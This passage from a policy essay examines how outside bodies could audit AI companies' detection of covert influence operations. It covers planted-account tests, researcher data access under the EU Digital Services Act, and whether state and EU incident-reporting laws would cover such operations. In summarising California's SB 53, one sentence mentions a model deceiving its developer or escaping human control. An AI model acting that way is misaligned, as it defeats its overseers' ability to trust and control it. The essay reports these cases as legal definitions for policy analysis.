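Tests with planted accounts avoid this problem. To keep such a test independent, an outside body could agree on the rules with a few of the company's lawyers, open the accounts without telling the company's investigators, and leave a sealed list of the accounts with a third party. When the test ended, everyone could compare the list with the company's bans. The testers would need the agreement because they would be breaking the company's rules on fake personas and could otherwise face a ban or a lawsuit. The agreement should also commit the company to publishing a bad result.

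Audits and planted accounts are the best places to start. Together they cover wrongful bans and missed operations, and few outsiders would need to read private conversations. Neither method would let the public judge a particular accusation against a government, so the most serious attributions would still need case files.

### Europe's right of access

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turned some of what Twitter had done voluntarily into a legal duty. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose, including to elections and public debate, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study these risks, and lets other researchers who meet certain conditions collect data that is already public.

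Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with EU privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission has since accepted commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions, but those parts of the case are separate from researchers' access to data.

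X's case has gone further. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers. The case has also become part of the American political dispute. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasoning in January 2026 and presented it as a secret censorship decision.

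In July 2026, X promised to process researchers' applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting it. The European Commission gave X six months to make the changes, followed by an outside audit (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, largely because of weaknesses in that audit. Researchers may therefore not know until early 2027, more than a year after the fine, whether their access has improved.

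Even a completed audit may not tell the public much. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the companies' risk assessments and audits lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. Their publication built an AI tool to help people search them.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Claude was not among the services designated that day.

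How much researchers will learn about influence operations depends on whether the Commission decides that OpenAI must assess the risks of ChatGPT's chat function, which it has not yet done. ChatGPT was designated under the DSA because of its search function, which had about 159 million users in the EU, but operators mostly use ChatGPT to write, translate and edit. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" that the risk assessment must cover. If the Commission agrees, vetted researchers would have a stronger case for requesting data on how OpenAI detects covert campaigns. If it disagrees, they might learn a lot about how ChatGPT cites news sites but little about who uses it to create fake ones.

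The right to public data will help less, because prompts are not public. Companies may also dispute what they have to provide. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) notes that neither the DSA nor its detailed rules on access define "data", and that platforms tend to interpret it as anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Researchers could use totals to count bans, but not to check an attribution. Access is also meant for studying risks within the EU, so a researcher interested in the Kenyan or Malaysian operation might not qualify.

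### Would an influence operation count as an incident?

Several newer laws require AI companies to report incidents to a public authority. Their definitions mostly leave out influence operations.

| Law | What a company has to report | Would an influence operation count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Only if it caused one of the listed harms |
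| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Almost never, since it closely follows California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315, in effect from the start of 2027 | Similar safety incidents | Probably not |

The European code comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in their most advanced models, including "harmful manipulation", meaning the large-scale or targeted distortion of people's beliefs or behavior. But they have to report an operation only if it counts as a serious incident, which means it caused one of the harms listed in the AI Act. Using a model to profile European voters illegally by religion might qualify, because EU law protects such data. The 70 fake news sites run by LKM, the French advertising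 agency, probably would not. Any report would go to the EU's AI Office, which does not have to publish it.

California's law is narrower. It defines a critical safety incident as death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. To meet that definition, the model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

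If ChatGPT had written the script for Dark Clark's fake recording about the water supply in La Paz, and the recording had set off riots that killed 60 people, SB 53 still would not have required OpenAI to report it, because people directed the operation and the model only wrote some dialogue.

The law's whistleblower protections have the same focus, covering employees who warn about catastrophic risks or violations of the law itself. Someone in the position of Sophie Zhang, the data scientist who objected to Facebook's delay in Honduras, would have to rely on other laws. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but auditors checking precautions against catastrophes will have little reason to examine how a company handles fake accounts.

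Legislators could add influence operations to these definitions, but requiring companies to report each case to a government would work poorly. Investigators may need months to work out who is behind an operation, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The authority that receives the report may also have an interest in the case. If India had had such a law, Facebook would have had to report the Indian Army's fake accounts to the Indian government.

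None of the three state laws requires companies to count the influence operations they find. A better law would require companies to publish yearly totals of the operations they banned and to let an independent auditor check the figures. It could also protect outside testers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules.
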